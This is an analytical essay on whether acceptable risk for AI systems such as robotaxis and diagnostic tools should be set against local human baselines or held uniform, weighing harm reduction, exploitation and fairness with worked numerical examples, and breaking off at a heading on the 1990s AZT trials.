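# Should acceptable AI risk be set relative to local human baselines?

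## What a local baseline is and how it changes a safety threshold

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, read medical scans and advise police forces on where to send officers. Because both these systems and the people whose work they take over sometimes cause harm, regulators commonly judge the systems by comparing them with those people. But people drive and diagnose better in some places than in others, so a system can improve on the human record in one region and fall short of it in another. This raises the question of whether the limit on a system's risk should follow the local record or stay the same everywhere. Medicine has a similar, older dispute about trials in poor countries, over the standard of care, which is the treatment researchers compare a new one with.

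Suppose testers find that a diagnostic system leads to 8 serious harms per million uses in each of two regions. In Region H, where clinicians are few and overworked, human diagnosis leads to 20 harms per million cases. In Region L, it leads to 5. Replacing clinicians with the system would prevent 12 harms per million cases in Region H and add 3 in Region L. If each region's health ministry requires only that the system do no worse than its own clinicians, the system passes in Region H and fails in Region L, although its measured risk is the same in both. These numbers are invented, but real baselines also differ between places. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives about one road death per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom.

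### Three rules for one system

Acceptable risk is the level of expected harm at or below which an operator may deploy a system. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the international guide for drafting safety standards, treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms and defines both as the level "accepted in a given context" based on a society's current values. The guide distinguishes between the workplace, public places and the home, but its definition does not settle whether a country or a city counts as a separate context. In April 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) pointed out that global governance efforts had not yet agreed on an acceptable level of risk for AI in general.

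Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that no reasonable society would want one level of risk to govern all its technologies, because people accept a risk together with its benefits. Someone can agree that power stations and cars should not share one limit and still want the same limit for the same car in every country.

The local baseline, *b*, is the rate of harm that people in a given place suffer now, without the AI system. The system's own rate of harm, *r*, is measured in the same units and covers harms of the same severity. A regulator can choose from three rules.

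- A relative threshold limits the system's risk to a fraction or multiple, *k*, of the local baseline: *r* ≤ *k* × *b*.
- A uniform threshold, *T*, is the same number, or the same described standard, everywhere: *r* ≤ *T*.
- A floor-plus-local rule combines a minimum standard that holds everywhere with an improvement on the local baseline: *r* ≤ *T* and *r* ≤ *k* × *b*. (The "floor" is a floor on safety, so in the formula it appears as a ceiling on risk.)

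Relative thresholds are familiar in transport. The German car industry has adopted the "positive risk balance" as a guide, which means a computer driver must be at least as safe as a human one. This is the relative rule with *k* = 1. Other proposals are stricter, with a smaller *k*. Koopman and Widen cite an influential argument for deploying automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers (*k* = 0.9), and a survey in which the tolerable level was four to five times as safe (*k* between 0.2 and 0.25).

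Older industries provide the clearest examples of uniform thresholds, which stay the same however dangerous life is locally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two. The American aviation limit on failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear limit makes a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable.

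A regulator can also state a uniform threshold in words. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is engaged. The draft United Nations regulation on these systems requires them to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes amending the explanatory text so that manufacturers would explain how they apply this level of safety while "accounting for national specificities". If the standard for competent driving differs between Region H and Region L, the same wording produces two values of *T*.

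The table applies the rules to the invented system, with *r* = 8.

| Rule | Limit in Region H (*b* = 20) | Result | Limit in Region L (*b* = 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, *k* = 1 | 20 | passes | 5 | fails |
| Relative, *k* = 0.5 | 10 | passes | 2.5 | fails |
| Uniform, *T* = 6 | 6 | fails | 6 | fails |
| Floor-plus-local, *k* = 1 and *T* = 6 | 6 | fails | 5 | fails |

The uniform threshold of 6 keeps the system out of Region H, which continues to have 20 harms per million cases instead of 8. Raising *T* to 10 admits the system to both regions, and Region L then has 3 more harms per million than before. No value of *T* admits the system to Region H but not Region L, because the system's rate is 8 in both. A relative threshold can admit it to Region H alone, but such a threshold is most lenient where people already suffer the most harm. At *k* = 1, a much worse system, with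 19 harms per million, would also pass in Region H.

The floor-plus-local rule guards against that, but a strict floor can also exclude the better system. With *k* = 1 and *T* = 10, the system that causes 8 harms passes in Region H and fails in Region L, while the one that causes 19 fails in both. With *T* = 6, the better system also fails in both. The floor sets the limit wherever the baseline is above *T* ÷ *k*, and the local comparison sets it wherever the baseline is lower. Koopman and Widen propose a similar rule with more parts. They would require a positive risk balance, conformance to industry safety standards, almost no negligent driving and no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups.

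Developers of general-purpose AI often use marginal risk, the risk that a system adds compared with a stated baseline, or *r* − *b*. A relative threshold with *k* = 1 requires marginal risk to be zero or less. The date of the baseline then matters a great deal. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can creep up unnoticed if the baseline shifts. Suppose Region L allowed each new system to be 10 per cent more harmful than the last and reset its baseline every time. The limit would start at 5.5 and pass 8 at the fifth system, so the region would now accept a product it had once rejected.

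### Whose performance sets the baseline

So far the baseline has been the average clinician's record. A regulator could instead measure the system against a competent worker, the best available worker, or no service at all.

An average takes in everyone who does the job, including people who should not be doing it. A car that crashes as often as the average driver is, in the words of Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, "somewhere between drunk and sober". The spread behind an average can be as wide as the gap between places. In 2017 road crashes killed 26.3 of every 100,000 American men in their early twenties, but only 6.2 of every 100,000 women in their early sixties, according to figures that the Open Road Law Blog quotes. (These are deaths per head and not per mile, so some of the difference may reflect how much each group travels.)

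Goodall estimated how much safer a competent driver is than the average driver, using an American study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over some 30 million miles with cameras and sensors in the car. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up about 18.7 per cent of the total but only 12.3 per cent of the crashes, so driving as a whole was about 1.5 times as risky as this kind of driving (0.187 ÷ 0.123). Counting only competent driving lowers the crash rate by about a third, from 20.2 per million miles to about 13.5. Nearly all of the reduction comes from attention, since attentive drivers had 13.5 crashes per million miles and drivers who were merely sober had 20.1. The reduction is approximate because Goodall had to infer the 18.7 per cent from the published figures for distraction.

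How people judge a crash can depend on whether they compare the car with an average driver or a competent one. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a Changing Lanes essay on the crash, argues that the car did well compared with an average driver, because it braked faster than a typical person would have. But the essay also argues that it failed by the standard of a careful professional, because a good bus driver who saw double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children on the pavement would have slowed down before anyone ran out.

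The essay also gives two reasons to hesitate over the stricter comparison, with a careful professional driver. First, nobody has yet written down in advance how cautious such a driver is in each situation, and in hindsight every crash looks like a lack of care. Second, a higher bar delays deployment, and meanwhile people who may be drunk or tired drive the miles that the system would have driven. The essay responds that the argument from delay would justify any system that beats the average driver, however it behaved around children.

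In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) compare a medical AI system with the best human who was reasonably available to make the decision. They specify "reasonably available" because the best diagnostician in a country cannot see every patient, and "best" because an available clinician may be poor at the job. They note that in practice the comparison will often be with whoever the system replaced.

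Where no human was providing the service, the baseline is the rate of harm without it, which is far from zero. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* estimates that 8 million people in low- and middle-income countries die each year of conditions that timely, high-quality care could treat. Some of these people received bad care, and others received none.

In the example, suppose that competent clinicians cause a third less harm than average ones, as Goodall found for drivers. Suppose also that the best available specialist causes 3 harms per million cases in Region H and 2 in Region L, and that untreated illness causes 60 per million in both. With *k* = 1 and the system still causing 8 per million, the results are as follows.

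| Comparator | Region H | Result | Region L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 20 | passes | 5 | fails |
| Competent worker | 13.3 | passes | 3.3 | fails |
| Best available | 3 | fails | 2 | fails |
| No service | 60 | passes | 60 | passes |

Moving from Region H to Region L cuts the limit to a quarter, while changing the baseline within Region H from the average clinician to the best available one cuts it to less than a sixth. On these assumptions, the two regions have similar limits when the baseline is either the best available clinician or no treatment, because specialists may have similar training and an untreated disease runs much the same course. A relative threshold then works almost like a uniform one. Two regulators who both say they use a local baseline may therefore disagree more than a regulator who uses one and a regulator who does not.

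The true baseline is often an average across people with different access to care. If three in ten patients in Region H see no clinician at all, the current rate of harm there is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 32 per million. The right figure for judging the system depends on whom it will serve. A ministry that sends it only to villages without a clinic should compare its rate of harm with 60 per million, and one that uses it to replace hospital staff should compare it with 20.

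Risk can also vary more within a country than between countries. Koopman and Widen report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, a wider gap than the one between the United States and the United Kingdom. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets in fair weather should therefore be compared with human drivers in those conditions. The baseline should also account for the cars' equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that cause 10 per cent fewer deaths than the existing fleet only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In this example, the computer driver makes the car more dangerous than it would be with a human driving, but the comparison with the old fleet hides this.

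### Three disputes that are easily confused

People who argue about local baselines are often arguing about different terms in the formulas. The dispute over whether AI should meet a different standard from humans is about *k*, and it would arise even if every place had the same baseline. Mainz and colleagues argue that the standard for AI should sometimes be lower, because a slightly less accurate system may cost much less, freeing money to treat other patients, or may detect a deadly disease earlier than any human could. They would therefore accept a *k* above 1 at times, though they allow that patients may be owed some minimum accuracy. People who want automated cars to be several times safer than human drivers want a *k* below 1.

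Whether poorer places should have a different standard from richer ones is a separate question, because it concerns the limit for the same system in two places. Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020), in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, expect tolerance of a system's unwanted effects to depend on how intolerable the current situation seems. In their example, elderly care, a country with too few carers may welcome an AI system that a country with a well-functioning workforce would regard as a loss. If the system gives worse care than people do, richer countries end up with one ethical standard and poorer countries with another. They call for shared rules that do not depend on context, at least until countries have had the chance to build their own institutions. However, richer countries do not always have better baselines. The United States is no poorer than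 the United Kingdom, but it has more than twice as many road deaths per mile. American roads would therefore get a laxer limit under a rule that follows the local baseline, but not under one that makes allowances for poverty.

The remaining dispute is about whether anyone has tested the system where it will be used. In the example, *r* was 8 in both regions, but in practice that is the figure most open to doubt. Mainz and colleagues acknowledge that some medical systems do not perform very well beyond the testing stage. If testers had measured the 8 in Region L's hospitals, and older scanners and different diseases raised the rate in Region H to 25, the system would meet Region H's generous threshold based on the test result but do more harm there than the clinicians it replaced.

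Local tests also need to be large. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's rate of harm is below *b* takes about 3 ÷ *b* uses without any harm. Goodall's figure for matching a competent driver, 222,400 miles without a crash, fits the same formula. For Region H's baseline of 20 harms per million uses, the test would need 150,000 harm-free uses. Region L would need four times as many, 600,000, because its better human record sets a lower baseline of 5 per million. If the system caused any harm during the trial, more testing would be needed.

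## The moral arguments for local and for uniform thresholds

Tests can show that a diagnostic system leads to 8 serious harms per million cases in Region H, where human diagnosis leads to 20, but not whether 8 is good enough. People who favour a local threshold point to the 12 harms per million cases the system would prevent. People who favour a uniform one ask why patients in Region H should get a product that Region L would reject. Both sides draw on older debates in medical ethics and in the philosophy of exploitation.

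### Fewer people hurt

The simplest argument for a local threshold is that a regulator should choose the option it expects to leave the fewest people seriously hurt. Where human care is poor or missing, that option may be an AI system that is mediocre by world standards, so the regulator should allow it there. Vota (2025) argues this for low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* He cites a World Health Organization estimate that the world is short of 2.8 million physicians, and says that the real choice in many places is between AI-assisted care and no care. He thinks health systems have a duty to use AI where it clearly outperforms the available alternatives, though he wants people to keep the parts of care that depend on trust and local knowledge.

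*Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (2025) argues that AI cannot work well where a health system lacks the basic resources to treat people, and that investing in AI there may do more harm than good. For example, a correct cancer diagnosis saves nobody if the nearest hospital has no surgeon. Supporters of local thresholds can accept this point and agree that the regulator should consider patients' eventual outcomes and what else the money could have bought. Their argument still holds if the system does more good than the alternatives.

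A reader of Vota's essay worried instead about responsibility. Patients can seek redress for a doctor's mistake, but an AI system cannot take responsibility, and if a physician has to be present at every use, the system saves no staff. But the law could hold someone else responsible. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, proposes that liability depend on how far a system operates without meaningful human review, so that the developer of a highly autonomous system would be strictly liable for its errors.

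Mainz and colleagues also consider what happens to patients, not only errors, in part of their case for holding medical AI to lower standards than humans. They define accuracy as the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, and argue that a less accurate system can save more lives if it is faster. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills roughly 30 per cent of patients. Each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8 per cent, and the Sepsis Watch system can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it shows clinically.

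In the paper's hypothetical comparison, clinicians assess 100 patients for sepsis and get 90 right, with five missed cases and five false alarms. Fifteen patients die: the five they missed and ten they diagnosed correctly but too late. The AI system gets only 80 right, with ten missed cases and ten false alarms, but it identifies the other cases early enough to save them all, so ten patients die, five fewer than with the clinicians. The paper describes all 100 patients as having sepsis, but the false alarms make sense only if some do not.

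Mainz and colleagues limit the argument to cases where delay does a lot of harm and unnecessary treatment does little. Sepsis fits because its main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids, although Mainz and colleagues acknowledge that overusing antibiotics increases resistance in the wider population. If the regulator counts deaths, this system meets an ordinary relative threshold with *k* = 1, since *r* is 10 and *b* is 15. It needs a lower standard only if the regulator counts errors instead.

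A related argument is that a uniform limit of 6 seems to be a case of levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The limit keeps the system from patients in Region H and does not help patients in Region L, whose own clinicians already do better than the system. If a policy that hurts some people and helps nobody cannot be an improvement, the uniform limit is a mistake.

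Persad and Emanuel (2017), in *The Case for Resource Sensitivity*, defend a similar conclusion about ordinary medicine. They describe a doctor who screens women in Chicago for cervical cancer with a Pap test and a DNA test for human papillomavirus. In Botswana she uses a much cheaper method, applying acetic acid to the cervix, looking for lesions and freezing the suspicious ones. Persad and Emanuel argue that cheaper, less effective care is often the best way to promote health. They argue that it also gives priority to the worst off and serves equality, since the gap between the two groups of women would be wider if those in Botswana had no screening.

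But the levelling-down argument depends on the product staying the same whatever the regulator does. If the developer can sell the current version in Region H, it has less reason to finish a version that causes 6 harms per million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes this as a strategic reason for banning an unfair deal, because a seller with a monopoly may make a better offer if the law forbids the bad one. It adds that the strategy fails in a highly competitive market, where sellers have no better offer to make.

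Waiting for a better offer is expensive, too. Suppose Region H has a million cases a year. A year without the current version costs 12 harms, and the improved version would then prevent 2 more harms a year than the current one. A one-year wait would take six years to pay off, even if it was certain to produce the improvement. (RAND has modelled the same kind of trade-off for self-driving cars.)

### Who chooses and who pays

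The people of Region H might say that the choice is theirs because they will bear the risk and get the benefit, and they know better than outsiders what they would give up for that benefit. If those who live with a trade-off have the right to make it, each country's regulator should set its own threshold. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026), a review of research on patients' worries, takes a moderate version of this view. It recommends that governments build on WHO's ethical standards but fit their rules to their own health systems and cultural traditions, and it calls globally uniform standards an unrealistic goal. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (2024) adds that countries relying on American or European approvals assume that the approval criteria also suit poorer places. For example, an algorithm from a rich country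 may fail to recommend treatments that are cost-effective in a poor one.

But a government does not always choose what its people would. Bærøe and colleagues object that many countries lack working democratic institutions through which citizens could weigh such risks. Governments are also under pressure to meet international health targets, and *Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?* (2026) notes that dependence on donors and limited capacity to regulate make digital health technology especially appealing in low-income countries. Defenders of local choice can reply that weak institutions at home do not give authority to a foreign regulator, who is even less accountable to local patients. In any case, the argument for local choice supports local decisions, not local baselines, because Region H could choose to adopt Region L's limit.

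Scarce resources are a more direct reason for different limits. Extra safety costs money, and a poor country may be able to prevent more harm by spending the same money elsewhere. If so, a stricter limit leads to more deaths than it prevents, and the right limit depends on what else the local budget could buy. *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* (Persad and Emanuel, 2016) discusses the HIV drug stavudine, which suppresses the virus but can damage nerves and cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The alternative, zidovudine, also has serious side effects and costs more. Persad and Emanuel conclude that WHO and others are mistaken to demand the same care in poorer countries as in rich ones. The same money can do far more good in some uses than in others. According to *The moral imperative toward cost-effectiveness in global health* (Ord, 2013), the least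 effective HIV intervention produces less than 0.1 per cent of the value of the most effective.

Mainz and colleagues' other reason for lower standards, besides speed, is that a cheaper system frees money for other patients. They cite a Singapore study of screening for diabetic eye disease, which found that AI could save about $15 million a year by 2050 without loss of accuracy. They also expect any loss of accuracy to be small. In a review of AI for bone and muscle scans, the systems did better than clinicians in 38 per cent of studies and worse in only 3.8 per cent, where the gap averaged about 5 per cent.

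Unlike the argument from speed, the argument from cost can require more harm to the patients the system serves. For every million cases in Region L, the system would add 3 harms, so the savings would have to prevent more than 3 comparable harms elsewhere. Mainz and colleagues imagine a cheap system that is slightly worse at finding stomach cancer, with the savings going to patients with broken ankles. A strict utilitarian would approve if the total benefit was large enough. Others would not let a small benefit to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few. Mainz and colleagues do not take sides, but say their argument holds when accuracy falls for milder diseases and the savings go to more serious ones.

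Economists often price these trade-offs using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together would be expected to save one life. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the value is $5 million. If 100,000 poorer people would each pay $2 for the same reduction, it is $200,000.

For small risks, one person's figure is approximately *u* ÷ *m*. Here *u* is how much better it is for that person to be alive than dead, and *m* is how much one more dollar is worth to them. Suppose *u* is 100 for both a rich person and a poor one, but a dollar is worth 0.00002 to the rich person and 0.0005 to the poor one. The results are again $5 million and $200,000. Both people value survival equally, but the poor person needs the money for food. (Income may also raise *u*, since a richer person can do more with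 the extra years.)

Many people reject using these figures to rank lives because the figures depend on how much money people can spare. A global regulator that used them would count a death in the poorer group as one twenty-fifth of a death in the richer one. Within a country, regulators can avoid such rankings by using an average. The US Department of Transportation, for example, applies one figure to all Americans, rich or poor.

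Defenders of the measure reply that it should be used to decide how a population spends its own money. If poor people were forced to buy as much safety as rich people do, they would have less food and medicine than they would choose for themselves. This reply works for a health ministry with a fixed budget. It works for a foreign developer deciding how safe to make a product for export only if the savings reach local patients through a lower price, because otherwise the developer saves its own money by increasing their risk.

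### Equal standing and unjust baselines

If everyone's life counts equally, it seems wrong for a developer to expose people in Region H to a risk that it could not impose in Region L, so the same limit should apply in both places. Claudia Dobles Camargo, an architect and former first lady of Costa Rica, makes a proposal in this spirit in *AI and the new Eternal Return*. She calls for a "Minimum Standard of Care for AI" that would bind companies and individuals who deploy AI beyond the reach of their own countries' regulators. She would base it on human rights law and human dignity, and would make companies responsible for the harm they cause, as in health care.

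Her main example is Worldcoin, a San Francisco company that scans people's irises to create a digital identity. In Argentina more than 100,000 people gave it biometric data in exchange for cryptocurrency worth about $50. The company also recruited in Indonesia, Sudan and Kenya, but its tokens were not available in the United States. Dobles Camargo cites an *MIT Technology Review* investigation that found Worldcoin's agents had used misleading advertising, collected more information than they admitted and failed to ensure informed consent. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025) uses the term "ethics dumping" for exporting unethical research practices of this kind.

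But counting lives equally does not automatically favour equal limits, because a limit of 6 leaves 12 more people hurt per million cases in Region H. The Worldcoin example differs because the company's alleged misconduct did not make anyone safer. Recruiters could have told people the truth about the data without depriving anyone of a diagnosis. Equal standing is therefore a strong reason for uniform rules on information, consent and redress, but a weaker one for a uniform numerical limit. Dobles Camargo's proposal contains no such limit, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether 8 harms per million is acceptable.

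Another objection to local thresholds is that the baseline may result from injustice, and an unjust baseline should not set the limit. Region H may have few clinicians because a colonial power never built medical schools, or because corrupt officials stole the health budget. People who are wronged keep their claim to decent care, but under a relative threshold they can demand less safety as their care gets worse. London raises a similar concern in *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* about clinical trials that exploit "the brute fact of social deprivation".

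According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks that a seller exploits a buyer when the seller gains more, and the buyer less, than they would have without some earlier injustice. Suppose that Region H would have had Region L's rate of 5 harms per million if nobody had wronged it. Without the injustice, it would have had no reason to buy a system that causes 8, so the developer's profit depends on the injustice.

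Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends many deals that others call exploitative, replies with the example of a contractor who charges the usual price to rebuild a house after an arson attack. The contractor profits from a crime but exploits nobody. Some bad baselines also have innocent causes, such as a local tropical disease. A critic of local thresholds can answer that the contractor is innocent because the price is the usual one. It would look more like exploitation if the contractor used worse materials than for other customers because a homeless family will accept anything. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke made a similar distinction. He thought that a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine, where the market price was higher, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally cost £100.

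### How a deal that benefits both sides can be wrong

Steiner's test still leaves a puzzle. Patients in Region H are better off with the system than without it, and the developer had no duty to sell it there. Suppose the developer could profitably supply the version that causes 6 harms per million, but offers only the version that causes 8 because it earns more. If staying away would have been acceptable, how can it be wrong to do something that leaves everyone better off?

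The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this line of defence the non-worseness claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them if you had the right to stay away, the deal benefits both sides, both sides consent, and it does not harm anyone else. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out that Wertheimer presented the claim as something an accused exploiter might say, and rejected it himself. Most theorists of exploitation are also sceptical. Medical research raises the same puzzle. According to Malmqvist, in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, the usual rules allow a sponsor not to run a trial in a developing country, but forbid a trial that exploits participants, even if they would benefit and agree to it.

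The conditions often don't hold for AI. A patient may not know that software is reading their scan, and a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi. But suppose all four conditions hold.

Faraci argues that the claim leaves out fairness. In his example, Owner offers Employee a job that pays too little to meet Employee's basic needs, although Owner could pay more and still profit. Employee accepts because every other option is worse. Faraci thinks Owner had no duty to hire anyone, but once the two of them produce something together, Owner must share the gains fairly, even though Employee agreed to the low wage. Similarly, if you owe me $100 and I accept $50 because I cannot make you pay the rest, you still owe me $50.

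If outsiders cannot force Owner to hire Employee on fair terms, they can only prevent the job, which would hurt Employee. Faraci concludes that Owner acts wrongly but that outsiders should still leave the deal alone. By the same reasoning, the developer might wrong patients in Region H by selling them the worse version, while a regulator that can only accept or refuse that version should accept it. But a health ministry can usually do more, such as license the system on condition that the better version replaces it, or pay part of the cost of the upgrade.

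Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, explains how an act can be wrong even though it is no worse than an acceptable alternative. He uses a case from Joe Horton in which a building is about to fall on two children. You can hold open an escape route, but doing so will crush both your arms, so you are permitted to refuse. If you do help, saving both children will injure you no more than saving one. Saving only one would then be wrong, even though it is better than saving neither. Muñoz's explanation is that the injury justifies refusing to help but doesn't justify saving one child instead of two.

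Similarly, the cost of entering Region H can justify the developer staying out, but not supplying the worse version when the better one costs no more. If the better version does cost more, the developer has some justification for supplying the worse one, and whether it is sufficient depends on how large the extra cost is compared with the harm.

Horton draws a different conclusion about exploitation, arguing that it is wrong to withhold a large benefit when providing it would cost nothing. On this view, a developer that could break even supplying the better version in Region H would act wrongly either by selling the worse version or by staying away. Muñoz replies that such a break-even deal may not exist. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard cases of exploitation give valid consent, so these cases may not be wrong.

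The state may be right to allow a deal even if it is wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a ban can leave vulnerable people worse off than the exploitation did. However, it gives two reasons for intervening in a deal that benefits both sides: the buyer may not know that better terms are available, or a ban may bring a better offer. It also describes Allen Wood's alternative of removing the vulnerability. For Region H, this would mean giving it enough clinicians to turn down a poor product.

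### Causing harm, and to whom

Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. In a well-known case by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one other person, and most people think the surgeon must not do it. If an operator causes the harms from deploying a system, while a regulator that refuses it only fails to prevent existing harms, then the regulator cannot simply subtract 8 from 20. Critics of local thresholds conclude that beating the local baseline is not enough.

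This distinction is less clear in medicine. When a system misses a tumour, the disease kills the patient, and Mainz and colleagues suggest that using a less accurate tool may be better described as withholding a benefit than as harming someone. A regulator that bans the system, meanwhile, actively stops others from providing help. Critics can reply that the distinction still matters for people the system affects directly, such as a cyclist hit by an automated car or someone police wrongly arrest on an algorithm's advice.

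Even so, the argument supports a uniform threshold only if one adds that people have a right not to face more than a certain level of risk, however much others benefit. Without that right, a regulator could give each harm that the system causes *w* times the weight of a harm that it prevents. The system would then pass if *w* × *r* ≤ *b*, which is a relative threshold with *k* = 1 ÷ *w*. With *w* = 2, the limit is 10 in Region H and 2.5 in Region L, so the system that causes 8 still passes in Region H. It would fail there only if *w* were above 2.5.

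A system may also harm different people from those it helps. The average can then improve while some people become worse off, and if it is unfair to make them bear more risk for everyone else's safety, beating the average baseline is not enough. Suppose that children make up a fifth of the cases in Region H and that clinicians cause 20 harms per million among both adults and children. A system that causes 4 harms per million among adults and 24 among children averages 8, but children are worse off with it.

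Xu gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. Training data contain relatively few children, doses depend on a child's weight and age, and small children cannot question a mistake. Xu cites a test in which a general-purpose language model got about 83 per cent of paediatric cases wrong. Newer models may do much better, but a regulator could not tell without separate results for children.

One objection to a rule against making anyone worse off is that it would block most improvements, because almost every policy leaves someone slightly worse off. A regulator could avoid this by checking only large, identifiable groups and allowing small differences. The regulator can also correct for a misleading average without a uniform limit by comparing each group's rate with that group's own baseline. The system in the example would then pass for adults and fail for children.

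### A second tier of service

A lenient limit may help preserve the conditions that justified it. Developers may send Region H their older versions, and a ministry with a cheap and tolerable system may delay training clinicians. Local clinicians' record then stays poor and continues to justify the lenient limit. If these predictions are right, and governments ought to bring standards of care closer together across regions, they have a reason to insist on the same limit everywhere.

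Bærøe and colleagues fear a related cycle in which AI replaces health workers, leaving fewer people to bring their experience of patients' needs into public debate, one of the main safeguards against harmful AI. Xu warns of regulatory arbitrage, in which developers deploy risky diagnostic systems where oversight is weak and patients there suffer from the errors.

Replies to Persad and Emanuel raise the same issue about medicine in general. Marlink (2017), in *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, agrees that pursuing the best option should not prevent a good one, but argues that responses to a health problem should change as circumstances do. London (2017), in *The Pluralism of Coherent Approaches to Global Health*, describes the task as helping the sick while upholding their rights and moving towards a more just order.

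However, refusing the system would not give Region H more clinicians, and it had too few before AI arrived. Xu also acknowledges that costly rules could protect large developers and shut out local ones. A ministry that fears a permanent second tier could instead license the system for a few years and then tighten the limit. A relative threshold can do some of this tightening automatically. Once patients in Region H suffer 8 harms per million instead of 20, the regulator can reset the baseline to 8, and with *k* = 1 the next system must do at least as well. This works only if the regulator lowers the baseline when care improves and refuses to raise it when care gets worse.

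### Where to set the floor

Under the floor-plus-local rule, the floor changes a decision only when a system beats the local record but falls short of the minimum standard. In those cases, local patients are at first worse off than they would be without the floor. The expected-harm and levelling-down arguments therefore apply to any numerical floor strict enough to change a decision. Defenders of such a floor have to show that it leads developers to supply something better, or that it prevents a wrong serious enough to justify the initial harm to patients.

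The table shows the effect of several possible floors in Region H, with *k* = 1. It assumes that the developer could profit from either of its two versions but would earn more from the one that causes 8 harms per million.

| Where the floor is | Limit in Region H | What Region H gets |
|---|---|---|
| At Region L's human record | 5 | Neither version, so 20 harms per million |
| At the best version the developer can supply at a profit | 6 | The better version, with 6, if the developer stays |
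| At a number that the current version meets | 10 | The current version, with 8 |
| Rules of conduct only | 20 | The current version, with 8, or a rival's with up to 20 |

Another possibility is a floor based on what patients need. The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think that a deal with a needy person is fair only if it gives them enough to meet their basic needs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and that two rich people can trade unfairly. A regulator also can't use the idea of basic needs to decide whether the right number of harms is 6 or 10.

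A more practical guide is the best version that the developer can supply at a profit. This fits Muñoz's view that someone who helps should not do so in a needlessly poor way, and patients lose nothing as long as the developer complies. But the developer might leave instead. If *p* is the chance that it complies, insisting on the better version gives an expected rate of 6*p* + 20(1 − *p*) harms per million. This is below the current version's rate of 8 only if *p* is more than 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A ministry that is less confident than this and wants to minimise expected harm should accept the current version, perhaps with a deadline for replacing it.

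Rules of conduct are easier to make uniform than a numerical risk threshold, because requiring honesty about a system's error rate rarely stops patients from getting care. For clinical AI, Xu proposes that richer countries require developers under their jurisdiction to meet minimum standards of disclosure and traceability wherever they deploy similar systems. Records would show which version of the model produced an answer, what sources it used and whether a clinician approved the result. Xu does not want to export rich countries' liability rules wholesale, since that could keep useful tools away from places with few doctors. Even record-keeping could be too expensive for some health systems without outside funding.

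If richer countries insist on a numerical floor that keeps a useful system out of Region H, they could compensate for the resulting harm. Bærøe and colleagues argue that high-income countries should compensate poorer ones for the benefits they give up under strict global rules, for example by helping to educate more health workers. In Region H, the compensation would have to prevent 12 harms per million cases to leave patients as well off as the system would have. Without it, a uniform floor exposes those patients to avoidable harm because of a principle that others chose for them.

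Several of these answers depend on whether developers improve their products or abandon the market when a regulator refuses them, whether a system performs as well in Region H as it did in testing, and whether ministries train fewer clinicians after they buy it. Moral argument cannot settle these factual questions. But two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to turn down a system that helps patients on unfair terms. Faraci argues that no theory-neutral argument settles whether such a deal is wrong, because the answer depends on whether fairness matters in itself or only people's welfare and freedom do.

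## Case history: drug trials in poorer countries and the standard of care

In the 1990s, medical researchers had to decide what they owed patients in poor countries that could not afford a better existing treatment. They were testing a short, cheap course of the drug zidovudine (AZT) to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies, and in most of the trials some women received a placebo. The dispute that followed changed the main international rules for medical research. The trial results have been available for years and settle some of the factual claims each side made.

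### The AZT trials

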